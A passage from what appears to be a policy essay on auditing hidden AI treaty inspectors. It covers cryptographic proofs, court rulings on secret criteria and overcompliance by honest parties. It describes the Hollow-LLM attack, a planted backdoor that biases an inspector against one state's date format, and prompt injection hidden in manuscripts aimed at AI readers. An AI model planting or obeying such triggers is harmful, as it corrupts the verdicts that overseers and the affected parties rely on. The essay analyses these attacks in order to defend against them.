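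*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes this arrangement for an AI that judges funding applications. Like an inspector, such an evaluator needs protection from planted instructions.

Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for sealed processing on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with factors in the hundreds for most proofs. The hardware also hides the weights from the operator and the files from the laboratory.

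In return, everyone has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could sign a false verdict. Duddu and He also leave out of scope *side-channel attacks*, in which someone infers secrets from physical signs such as timing or power use. The MIRI design instead reruns the work on machines that each side trusts, which would require giving those machines the secret weights.

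A mathematical proof doesn't depend on any manufacturer. The laboratory could therefore combine the two methods, using sealed hardware to protect the secrets and a proof to establish the verdict. A state that broke into the hardware might steal the weights or the files, but it couldn't prove a false verdict.

Other forms of evidence need neither special hardware nor a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to all the internal values of a run and reveals only those along certain paths through the network. The method takes milliseconds. Its security relies on the observation that different models produce distinguishable internal values, but a state might find a way around this. Its proofs can also include some of the weights, so repeated use might gradually expose a hidden inspector.

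### Valid proofs of a bad inspector

A valid proof can still be misleading about the model behind it. Xia and colleagues describe the *Hollow-LLM attack*, in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller one. The proof is still correct because the provider did run the model it committed to. A laboratory under pressure to save money, or to produce a weak inspector, could do the same, so a proof of the verdict needs to come with a proof that the inspector is competent.

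Software faults can also undermine a proof. In the version of zkLLM's code that Xia and colleagues used, nothing tied the values of the weights to the claim being proved, and a proof still passed after they changed only the weights. Rivals would have to examine the proof software as carefully as they would an open inspector. This would not help a cheat, since the software contains no information about the hidden weights.

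### The limits of a proved test score

If a hidden inspector gives the right verdict on all 1,000 cases in a random test, its true error rate on cases of that kind is very likely below 0.3%. But an adaptive party will look for a violation of some other kind, and the score doesn't measure how often the inspector gets those wrong. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a purpose.

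If the parties know the test set in advance, a cheating party would choose a violation unlike any of the test cases, because an inspector that passes the test probably handles those cases well. The laboratory could also train the inspector on the test.

Keeping the test secret until the laboratory commits to the weights solves the second problem. It protects against the first only temporarily, because everyone who checks the proof needs to see the test texts. The next update therefore needs a new set of texts.

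Someone also has to write the secret cases. A state that wrote them could leave out the kind of violation it was planning, or include lawful cases that resembled its own disguised projects, so that an inspector had to be lenient toward such projects to score well. Each side could instead write half of the cases, commit to them along with the correct verdicts, and reveal them after the laboratory has committed to the inspector. Each state would still know half of the test beforehand, and the two might disagree about the correct verdicts once they saw each other's cases. A joint random draw would be a fair way to choose among the proposed cases, but the test would still lack any case that nobody proposed.

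### An update that singles out one party

Suppose one state infiltrates the laboratory and trains the next inspector to report a violation in doubtful cases whenever the files use its rival's date format. The laboratory commits to this inspector and uses it for everyone, so the laboratory satisfies procedural regularity. It can prove that each verdict came from this inspector and, if the bias came from tampered data, that it followed the agreed training procedure. If no test case combines a doubtful situation with that date format, the inspector can get an excellent score and agree with its predecessor throughout the test.

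Random tests are unlikely to expose a rare trigger. If one case in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 random cases has less than a 10% chance of including it. A trigger that depends on an unusual phrase might never appear in a test.

Paired tests would be better at finding this kind of bias. The auditor would submit each case twice, once as if it came from each state, and the laboratory would prove that the verdicts matched. The parties could also require the program to remove names and convert dates and file formats to a common standard before the model reads anything, and make that step part of the proof. But language, coding style or the layout of a facility might still identify the owner. The auditor can also test only for differences it thinks of.

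The parties want a guarantee that covers every possible file. Kroll and colleagues' *Accountable Algorithms* recommends identifying a system's invariants, which it defines as facts that hold regardless of input. A relevant invariant here would be that the verdict never depends on who owns the files. The systems described above prove what a language model did with particular inputs, but none proves an invariant of this kind.

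The laboratory could compensate by publishing each inspector's weights when it retires the model. The original commitment would show that these were the weights it had used. Each party could then rerun its own inspections with the date formats or other details altered and see whether the verdicts changed. With the weights, the parties could search for a trigger much more thoroughly than any test of an undisclosed model allows, and that prospect might deter the laboratory from planting one.

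Publication would also reveal the retired inspector's blind spots, and its successor would probably share some of them. If the laboratory waits longer to publish, parties can learn less about the inspector in use, but a wrongly accused party must also wait longer for the evidence that would clear it. Courts have already had to decide whether people can be made to accept decisions based on criteria they aren't allowed to see.

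## Court rulings and official practice on secret selection criteria

Tax and benefits agencies often hide how they choose whom to investigate, arguing that people who knew the criteria would adapt to them. These criteria only select cases, and an official must still investigate before finding a violation. An answer-only inspector has more power because its verdict may itself be the finding of a violation. If people object to secret selection criteria, they will probably object more to secrecy about such an inspector.

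### The American audit score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives tax returns a DIF (discriminant function) score, which rates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. The formula is secret, and a federal statute protects it. According to the text published by govinfo, the US government's document service, no law requires disclosure of the standards for selecting returns, or of the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement".

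Congress added this rule in 1981, during a lawsuit over tapes of tax data. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Long v. U.S.*, the government had argued that the tapes might identify individual taxpayers, but an appeals court upheld an order to release the tapes. The Supreme Court put the order on hold, and Congress then changed the law.

The IRS applies the rule even to single scores. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an email in which the agency's lawyers, asked about evidence in a lawsuit, say they would withhold a DIF score.

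The arrangement has lasted more than forty years, so secret criteria can survive in a system that people broadly accept. It probably helps that an audited taxpayer deals with an official, who has to justify any extra tax but never the score itself, and that the taxpayer can appeal.

### Racial disparity in audits

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check whether the IRS selected taxpayers for audit fairly. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined the results of selection instead of the formula in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. According to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*, a partnership with the Treasury gave the team access to 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014.

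The researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process took no account of race. The figure is a range because the researchers had to estimate race, which the IRS doesn't record.

An important part of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues attribute this disparity largely to a policy decision. The IRS prioritized finding overclaimed refundable credits, which it pays even to people who owe no tax, over finding other errors. They calculate that if the IRS audited the same number of EITC claimants but targeted total underreported tax, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detect more noncompliance, though the audits would cost more because more of them would involve business income.

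The DIF score may not have caused this disparity, since the IRS selects many EITC audits with separate software. But the disparity does show that a selection rule can treat groups very differently without mentioning them. A treaty inspector could do the same if its designers trained it mainly on the kinds of violation that one side was likely to commit.

An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. The IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, responded that May in a letter to the Senate, writing that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. In September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits. The IRS could do this without publishing its selection criteria. But the correction depended on the Treasury being willing to open its records to researchers,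 and by then the audits in the data were about nine years old.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system that linked government records to find people who might be committing benefits or tax fraud or breaking labor laws. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. When it flagged someone and an analyst confirmed the case was worth investigating, the government filed a "risk report", which it could keep for up to two years. It had no duty to tell the person. In February 2020 the Hague District Court declared the legislation behind the system unlawful (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

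The State told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records for discrepancies. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, with less probable indicators worth more, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. The State would not disclose the model or the indicators because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It also gave the court no other information that would let the judges check its description, so they concluded that they could not assess whether it was correct.

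The court accepted much of the rest of the State's case. Nobody disputed the State's estimate that welfare fraud alone came to between half a billion and one billion euros, and the court agreed that there was a pressing need to act. It also held that using risk profiles was not unlawful in itself. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be proportionate, and the judges gave several reasons why they could not find that this interference was.

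One concern was that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it. Another was discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links with low income or an immigrant background. Analysts checked potential hits for errors, but their method was also secret, so the court could not tell whether the checks removed any bias.

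Oversight was also weak. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary for a project, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole before it began. A steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members came from bodies that had an interest in catching fraud.

The court refused the claimants' request for an order to disclose the risk models, saying that no such duty followed from its ruling. It objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" of further legal safeguards to compensate, so a secret model with strong independent review might have passed. A cryptographic proof about the hidden model could have shown that it was a simple decision tree, but not that its indicators were fair.

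Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. If so, the secrecy was reducing support for the system among the authorities it was meant to help, as well as among the people it was used to assess.

### A British refusal to confirm or deny

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tried to hide even whether it used AI. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, whose business specializes in tax relief for research and development (R&D), asked how HMRC's R&D relief compliance team used large language models. HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. It then would neither confirm nor deny that the information existed. The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) compares this change of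 position to forcing a genie back into its bottle.

HMRC argued that details of its methods and technology could help people evade its controls. The Information Commissioner, who regulates access to official records, agreed because would-be fraudsters find it harder to judge their chances when they don't know what HMRC uses. Models of opacity partly support this reasoning, since a violator who guesses wrong may fail. The hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts also suggest that the risk was real, because some authors tried to manipulate an AI reader knowing only that one might read their work.

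HMRC, however, had offered no evidence for its arguments, and in August 2025 the tribunal ruled against it, calling the risk of increased fraud unsubstantiated. The tribunal also thought HMRC's secrecy was doing harm. Claimants had received letters with apparent signs of AI writing, such as American spellings, and some letters did not fit the facts of the claim. HMRC's silence reinforced a suspicion that its officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, and feeding confidential research into it.

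The tribunal found it plausible that this distrust was discouraging honest claims, though the evidence is thin. Annual claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000, but HMRC had also begun to challenge about 20% of claims, up from between 2% and 5%, which could deter people whether or not a computer wrote the letters. These figures came from Elsbury, and the Commissioner did not attend the hearing to dispute them. The tribunal gave part of its reasoning in a confidential annex.

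*Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reports that the Commissioner decided not to appeal and that HMRC had until September 18, 2025 to respond. HMRC had to say whether it held the information, but it could still refuse to release the contents if it gave its legal grounds. The ruling therefore protects knowledge that an AI is in use more firmly than knowledge of how it works.

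### A French agency that published its model

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to decide which to check. In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9% of the households that received benefits, according to *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations. The organizations have asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to end the scoring.

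CNAF had refused to disclose the source code of the algorithm in use. On January 15, 2026, it published the code of a new version and presented this as a step toward transparency. Five days later, according to the filing, it was still defending secrecy before the court without mentioning the publication. It had not yet released the previous version, which was in use when the dispute began.

The published files include the weight of each variable, so a household can work out what raises its score. Comparing checks based on the new scores with random checks could provide a rare measurement of how much people game a published model. If the score-based checks find fewer errors each year while the random checks find as many as before, gaming would be a likely cause, though distribution shift could also explain it.

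Objections continued after publication, but transparency shifted the argument from whether the model had some unknown bias to whether a known pattern in its scores was lawful. An internal CNAF study from 2025 compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all households. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the study identified discriminatory effects. The filing reports that single parents, especially women, and people on several benefits were overrepresented among the high scores in both the old and new versions of the model. CNAF replied that the study was not reliable evidence of discrimination and that its targeting naturally falls more on low-income households than on wealthier ones.

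Some of CNAF's advisers doubted that targeting would remain acceptable. In minutes published by CNAF (2025), a working group of its ethics committee warned of strong distrust of targeting models and said that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. Random selection has no criteria to hide, but it may find fewer serious violators, as the trial in Gujarat suggested.

### The legal debate about gaming

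Legal scholars have tried to work out when the fear of gaming justifies secrecy. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe how designers can respond to gaming by hiding an algorithm's criteria, making them more complicated or changing them frequently, and how people then adapt again.

Bambauer and Zarsky judge both gaming and countermeasures by their effects on accuracy, fairness between groups, efficiency and personal autonomy, so either can be good or bad. These aims can conflict. A more complicated model may be harder to game, for example, but it is also harder for an honest person to understand and for a wrongly flagged person to challenge. On this view, an agency can't justify hiding its model just by showing that people would game it.

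In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg are more skeptical of the argument for secrecy. They think people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They see a case for secrecy only where a criterion is loosely tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know, people can easily change how they score on it, and doing so would lead to a mistaken decision.

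The table applies these questions to three criteria. The first comes from an earlier Dutch project that compared benefit recipients' declared living situations with their water use. The second is a discrepancy that the State mentioned in the SyRI case, and the third is hypothetical.

| Criterion | Tie to the violation | Ease of altering it | Mistaken decision if altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water use that doesn't fit the declared household | Loose | Easy | Yes |
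| Claiming one benefit as a single person and another as a married couple | Close | Easy, by correcting a claim | No, if the correction is truthful |
| The claimant's age | Loose | Practically impossible | Does not arise |

The water criterion is the only one an agency clearly has a reason to keep secret. Publishing the second criterion would mostly prompt people to correct their claims, as the agency wants, although a few might change the wrong claim. People can't alter their age to avoid selection, so hiding that criterion would protect the agency from criticism but wouldn't prevent fraud.

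The age example also qualifies the earlier advice to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. A trait that nobody can change cannot be gamed, but people may reasonably object to being investigated for it.

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about gaming are overblown and that useful disclosure is often possible. An agency could publish most of its criteria and withhold the few that fail their three-question test. This approach is convincing for a score built from separate, named variables, but it is harder to apply to a language model that reads whole files, because nobody can list the model's criteria and test each one. The agency would instead have to test the model against adaptive opponents, and the laboratory results suggest that many such models are easy to game.

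### From citizens to sovereign states

A taxpayer can take the tax authority to court but can't opt out of the tax system. States usually can't make a rival submit to a judge, but they can reject an inspector or leave a treaty, so doubts that a court might settle for a taxpayer could end an agreement between states. Rivals will probably tolerate less secrecy than the IRS has maintained, because Congress could rewrite the law when the government was losing a case, while no state can rewrite a treaty alone.

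The practical difficulty in the SyRI case also applies when an AI inspects a state, although the judgment's legal basis does not, because states have no right to private life. The Dutch State could not prove a simple claim about its own model to judges in its own country while refusing to show them anything. A laboratory that assured a rival government that a hidden inspector was unbiased would start with less trust than the Dutch State had.

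Independent review before use is also worth copying. British tribunals can read evidence that one side never sees, and the tribunal in Elsbury's case did so. States would need an equivalent, such as a panel of experts accepted by both sides that examines a hidden inspector in confidence. The panel would have to include people whose job is not to find violations, because the court criticized SyRI's steering group for lacking them. Each state would also worry that its rival's experts might leak what they learned, so the panel would have to be small or closely supervised.

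Checking outcomes, as Elzayn and colleagues did, is less promising. A treaty with two parties won't produce 780,000 audits, though an inspector that judged thousands of records from each side's data centers might produce enough verdicts to compare. Even then, if it flagged one state twice as often, that state might have broken the rules twice as often. The IRS can estimate true noncompliance by auditing a random sample of returns in depth, but rivals won't allow each other that kind of access.

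Cofone and Strandburg's three questions apply to states as well as citizens, but the answers differ. A government can rewrite archives, set up companies and instruct officials to keep a story consistent, whereas a benefit recipient can't easily alter bank records or employment history. States can therefore game more criteria, which strengthens the case for hiding the criteria from them, although they are also the least likely to accept that secrecy.

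## Evidence on overcompliance and chilling effects among honest parties

Hiding an inspector's criteria from cheats also hides them from honest parties, who must then guess what the inspector will report. Because a false alarm could end a treaty or ruin a company, an honest laboratory may cancel a lawful project, avoid certain words in its records, or declare far more than the rules require. This is *overcompliance*, giving up lawful conduct to avoid being wrongly reported. It doesn't show up in an inspector's error rate, which may even improve because honest parties have dropped the lawful conduct that caused false alarms.

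In the earlier example, the social burden came from having to reach a known threshold. A party that doesn't know the threshold also needs a safety margin.

### Caution under an uncertain rule

Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied this problem for courts in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and an article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the working paper's model, a party chooses a level x of some activity, such as how many trains a railroad runs past fields that the trains' sparks could set on fire. The activity benefits the party by B(x) and harms others by L(x). The party doesn't know what limit a court will set, only the probability F(x) that the limit will be below x. If the limit is below x, the party pays for all the harm, so its expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x).

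Let x* be the level that is best for society, where a little more activity would add as much harm as benefit. At that level, a small increase in activity changes the party's expected gain at the rate

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where a prime means a rate of change. The part before the minus sign encourages too much activity, because the party may escape liability and so expects to pay for only some of the extra harm. The part after it encourages caution, because each step makes it more likely that the party will have to pay for everything. Uncertainty can therefore produce either too much caution or too little.

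A simpler example shows both results. Suppose a treaty limits some activity to 100 units, each unit is worth 1 to a laboratory, and a "violation" verdict carries a fixed penalty of 100. The table gives the chance of that verdict under three inspectors, with the laboratory's expected gain in parentheses.

| Units of activity | Perfect inspector | Inspector that errs near the limit | Inspector that barely responds to activity |
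|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% (80) | 0% (80) | 20% (60) |
| 90 | 0% (90) | 20% (70) | 25% (65) |
| 100 | 0% (100) | 50% (50) | 30% (70) |
| 110 | 100% (10) | 80% (30) | 35% (75) |
| 120 | 100% (20) | 100% (20) | 40% (80) |

The laboratory does best at 100 units under the perfect inspector and at 80 under the one that errs near the limit, where it gives up a fifth of its lawful activity. Under the inspector that barely responds, it does best by breaking the rule and running 120 units, because caution hardly reduces its risk.

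Calfee and Craswell show that overcompliance is quite likely even when errors are equally likely in either direction. It is most likely when even a slight violation carries a large penalty. If the penalty instead starts at zero and grows with the extra harm, uncertainty leads only to too little caution. An answer-only inspector makes such a penalty difficult to set, because "violation" doesn't indicate how serious the violation was. Parties that dislike risk have an even stronger reason to overcomply.

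Uncertainty can also hurt a party that hardly changes its conduct. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that it makes a regulator more likely to object to conduct the party had chosen carefully. They think this is why large companies sometimes accept less favorable rules in exchange for clear ones. A state might likewise prefer a strict but predictable inspector to a more lenient one whose judgments are hard to predict.

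Publishing an inspector still leaves some uncertainty about how it will answer. In the tests of Agentic Witnessing, many answers to vague questions changed when the same Auditor examined the same code again.

### Honest writers and AI detectors

Software that looks for AI-written text is the closest existing case. Schools and universities use it to judge students' work. It often gives a score without evidence, and an honest student can be accused of misconduct. In *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Davalos and Yin describe an autistic student whose teacher relied on such a tool to accuse her of using AI. The accusation threatened her place at the university, and she disputed it.

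Early detectors often mistook human writing for AI output. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged used more predictable wording than the rest, which suggests that the detectors were penalizing a limited vocabulary.

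Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, the paper that reports this reply, also compared Reddit posts from forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. With all posts cut to 300 words, a detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the detector dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

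Detectors also differ enormously in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the manuscripts. Those that flagged nearly everything may have had unsuitable default settings. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't measure bias against non-native speakers. One of its authors works for the company that supplied the data.

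In the study, human editing of the same manuscripts reduced one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but increased another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. An honest author who hires an editor as a precaution could therefore make a false accusation more likely, and can't tell whether editing will help or hurt without knowing which detector will be used.

Two current commercial detectors did much better on text written without AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research-paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any, so their false-alarm rates on such text are probably below about 1%. On 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

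Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. Greater use of AI in theology seems at least as likely to explain the difference as theologians' writing style. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long words and academic vocabulary, but if style alone set off the detector, it should also have flagged some older theology abstracts.

People who use AI in permitted ways may now face the greater risk. When the researchers had a language model improve the prose of human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Both detectors flagged about 4% or fewer of the AI-produced texts after a commercial tool for avoiding detection had rewritten them. An author who openly polishes a text with AI is thus much more likely to be flagged than one who conceals its use. The comparison somewhat overstates the risk to cautious authors,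 because the model was told to do more than correct grammar.

### What students do about false alarms

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in Britain in December 2025. Of these, 42% said they were less likely to use AI for their studies because they feared their institution would accuse them of cheating, down from 53% a year earlier. Some of them were presumably giving up permitted help, but the figure also includes students whom the fear kept from cheating. One student who felt AI had made university worse described the anxiety of "avoiding certain words in essays because it might flag up as AI".

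Three-quarters of British students who used AI felt stressed about detectors wrongly flagging their work, according to a YouGov poll paid for by the student-support company Studiosity and reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026). The share was 81% among international students and 74% among domestic ones, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). The poll did not measure how many honest students had changed the way they write.

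In To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI*, a 16-year-old recommends running honest essays through a detector before submitting them, and mentions a friend who had to show a teacher a document's editing history to clear himself. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student who had always written her own work but began testing her drafts with AI tools and adjusting them.

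Another student responded to a false accusation by subscribing to several AI services and studying how detectors work. According to Techdirt (2026), the student decided not to tell other professors, expecting them to take it badly. An honest party that prepares for an inspector in this way looks much like a dishonest one, so an inspectorate that treated private testing as a sign of guilt would wrongly suspect some of the most anxious honest parties.

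The one experiment on warnings provides little evidence about honest writers. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot available and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the results. The two groups' texts didn't differ on any measured feature, and both groups copied heavily from the chatbot. Yet when 251 judges compared pairs of texts, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The statistical test treated all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they involved only 41 texts, so one or two unusual writers could account for the result. The writers also had nothing to lose if the detector flagged them.

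Warnings can have a clearer effect when people know what to avoid. Tabach cites a study at the University of Botswana in which plagiarism fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after teachers told students about plagiarism-detection software. Students can avoid copying without changing their honest work, but "writing that looks like AI" has no such clear boundary.

Some students may drop a course instead. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes an unprecedented number of students dropping the author's courses in the first week, after hearing about AI detection and penalties. Reagle suspects that many wanted to avoid a course that policed AI misuse. Honest students who feared a false alarm would also have had a reason to leave, and the enrollment figures don't show how many students of each kind did.

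### Banks that report too much

Parties can also overcomply by disclosing too much. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who use the reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank that fails to report money laundering may be fined. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so the authorities receive more reports but less information.

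Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to prepare, and the bank expects a fine of $10,000 for each case of money laundering it fails to report. It will report any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $1 million, it will report anything with more than a 0.01% chance. With a high enough fine it would report everything, and the authorities could not use the reports to decide where to look.

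In an earlier version of the paper (2006), Takáts found the available evidence consistent with this model. But a rise in reports alone doesn't establish the effect, because banks would also file more if laundering increased or if they got better at recognizing it.

Italian data provide a more direct test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so at least some of the extra caution was useful. This doesn't refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive penalties rather than inspections.

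An AI treaty could create the same incentive if it required laboratories to declare any training run that might break a rule. A laboratory might declare thousands of harmless runs for fear that the inspector would find one it had left out. A dishonest laboratory could do the same to hide one important run among the harmless ones.

### Lawful reading under surveillance

People may give up lawful conduct just because someone might be watching, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. In June 2013 the press revealed PRISM, a secret American internet surveillance program, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism, even though reading them was legal.

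Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes how Penney used monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the revelations, and measured the gap between the lines at the time of the revelations. Views dropped immediately by more than 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30% that was larger for the topics survey respondents considered most private.

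The Signpost notes that the data covered only visits from desktop computers, which phones were gradually replacing. That shift could explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. But there were only 32 monthly totals. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had also probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

Other studies suggest a smaller or shorter effect. A team at MIT found a fall of about 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms, according to The Signpost. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions earlier work in which the dip lasted only a few months. The evidence that some people avoided lawful reading is fairly good, but the 30% figure is uncertain.

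These readers had little reason to expect punishment, and they didn't know what, if anything, would attract attention. Staff at an inspected laboratory would have more to fear. They might stop discussing biological weapons in writing even if their job was to keep an AI model from helping to build them, which would harm the laboratory's safety work.

### How countermeasures affect honest parties

None of these studies compared how honest people behave under different countermeasures, such as keeping the inspector secret or publishing it. The expected effects in the table are therefore inferences, though data on detectors' errors support some of them.

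| Countermeasure | Expected effect on overcompliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Secret criteria | Usually an increase | Theory, and data on how differently detectors respond to the same editing |
| Rotation | An increase if the inspectors raise different false alarms | Calculation, and data on seven detectors |
| Random timing of a published inspector | Little change unless penalties rise | Theory only |
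| Stricter threshold | Usually an increase | Theory; detector data show only small changes in false alarms |

Secrecy makes it hard for an honest party to know how much caution is enough, or even which changes would help. It is likely to increase overcompliance when false alarms are common and expensive. But it could reduce overcompliance if the party believes that caution won't lower its risk, as with the unresponsive inspector in the earlier example.

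Varied inspectors make a pool harder to cheat, but they can also restrict honest parties more, because under rotation those parties may have to satisfy every inspector. Suppose each of ten inspectors wrongly flags 5% of a laboratory's lawful practices. A laboratory that knows which inspector it will face can drop just that 5%. If it might face any of the ten, it has to drop about 40% to be safe when their false alarms are independent, but only 5% when all ten wrongly flag the same practices.

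The seven detectors tested in 2023 flagged, on average, about three-fifths of the 91 TOEFL essays, but only 2 essays passed all seven. Students who didn't know which of these detectors they would face would have had to rewrite almost every essay to be sure of passing.

**Random inspection** leaves the rule as clear as before if the inspector is public. In the earlier example, suppose the inspector that errs near the limit visits in only one period in ten. With the penalty still at 100, the laboratory would do best to break the rule and run 120 units. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would restore deterrence but also bring back the overcompliance, and a risk-averse laboratory might be even more cautious.

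Random timing can also make inspected parties cautious on more days. American local governments were more likely to ask residents to drive less on days when air monitors were running. If they couldn't predict the monitoring days, they might make these requests more often, and residents would give up more lawful driving.

A stricter threshold makes the inspector report violations on weaker evidence. Calfee and Craswell find that tightening a standard usually makes parties more cautious, though by less than the change in the standard. But if the chance of liability changes very abruptly near the standard, tightening it can lead some parties to stop trying to comply.

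Moving the threshold may make little difference in practice. When Karr and colleagues lowered the score needed for a flag from 0.6 to 0.4, the share of recent original abstracts that Pangram flagged rose from 14.9% to 15.8%, and the share of AI-written abstracts it missed fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. Most of Pangram's scores were evidently not near the threshold, so adjusting it could protect few honest authors and catch few additional dishonest ones.

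*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that a detector judging from a single text alone can catch more AI-written work only by making more false accusations. Fortune (2026) reports that some teachers now ask students to show or explain how they wrote their work. An inspectorate could similarly let a laboratory answer a provisional "violation" verdict with dated records of its work. The laboratory would need to know what the inspector objected to, which a one-word verdict doesn't reveal, but a more detailed verdict would also help a cheat.
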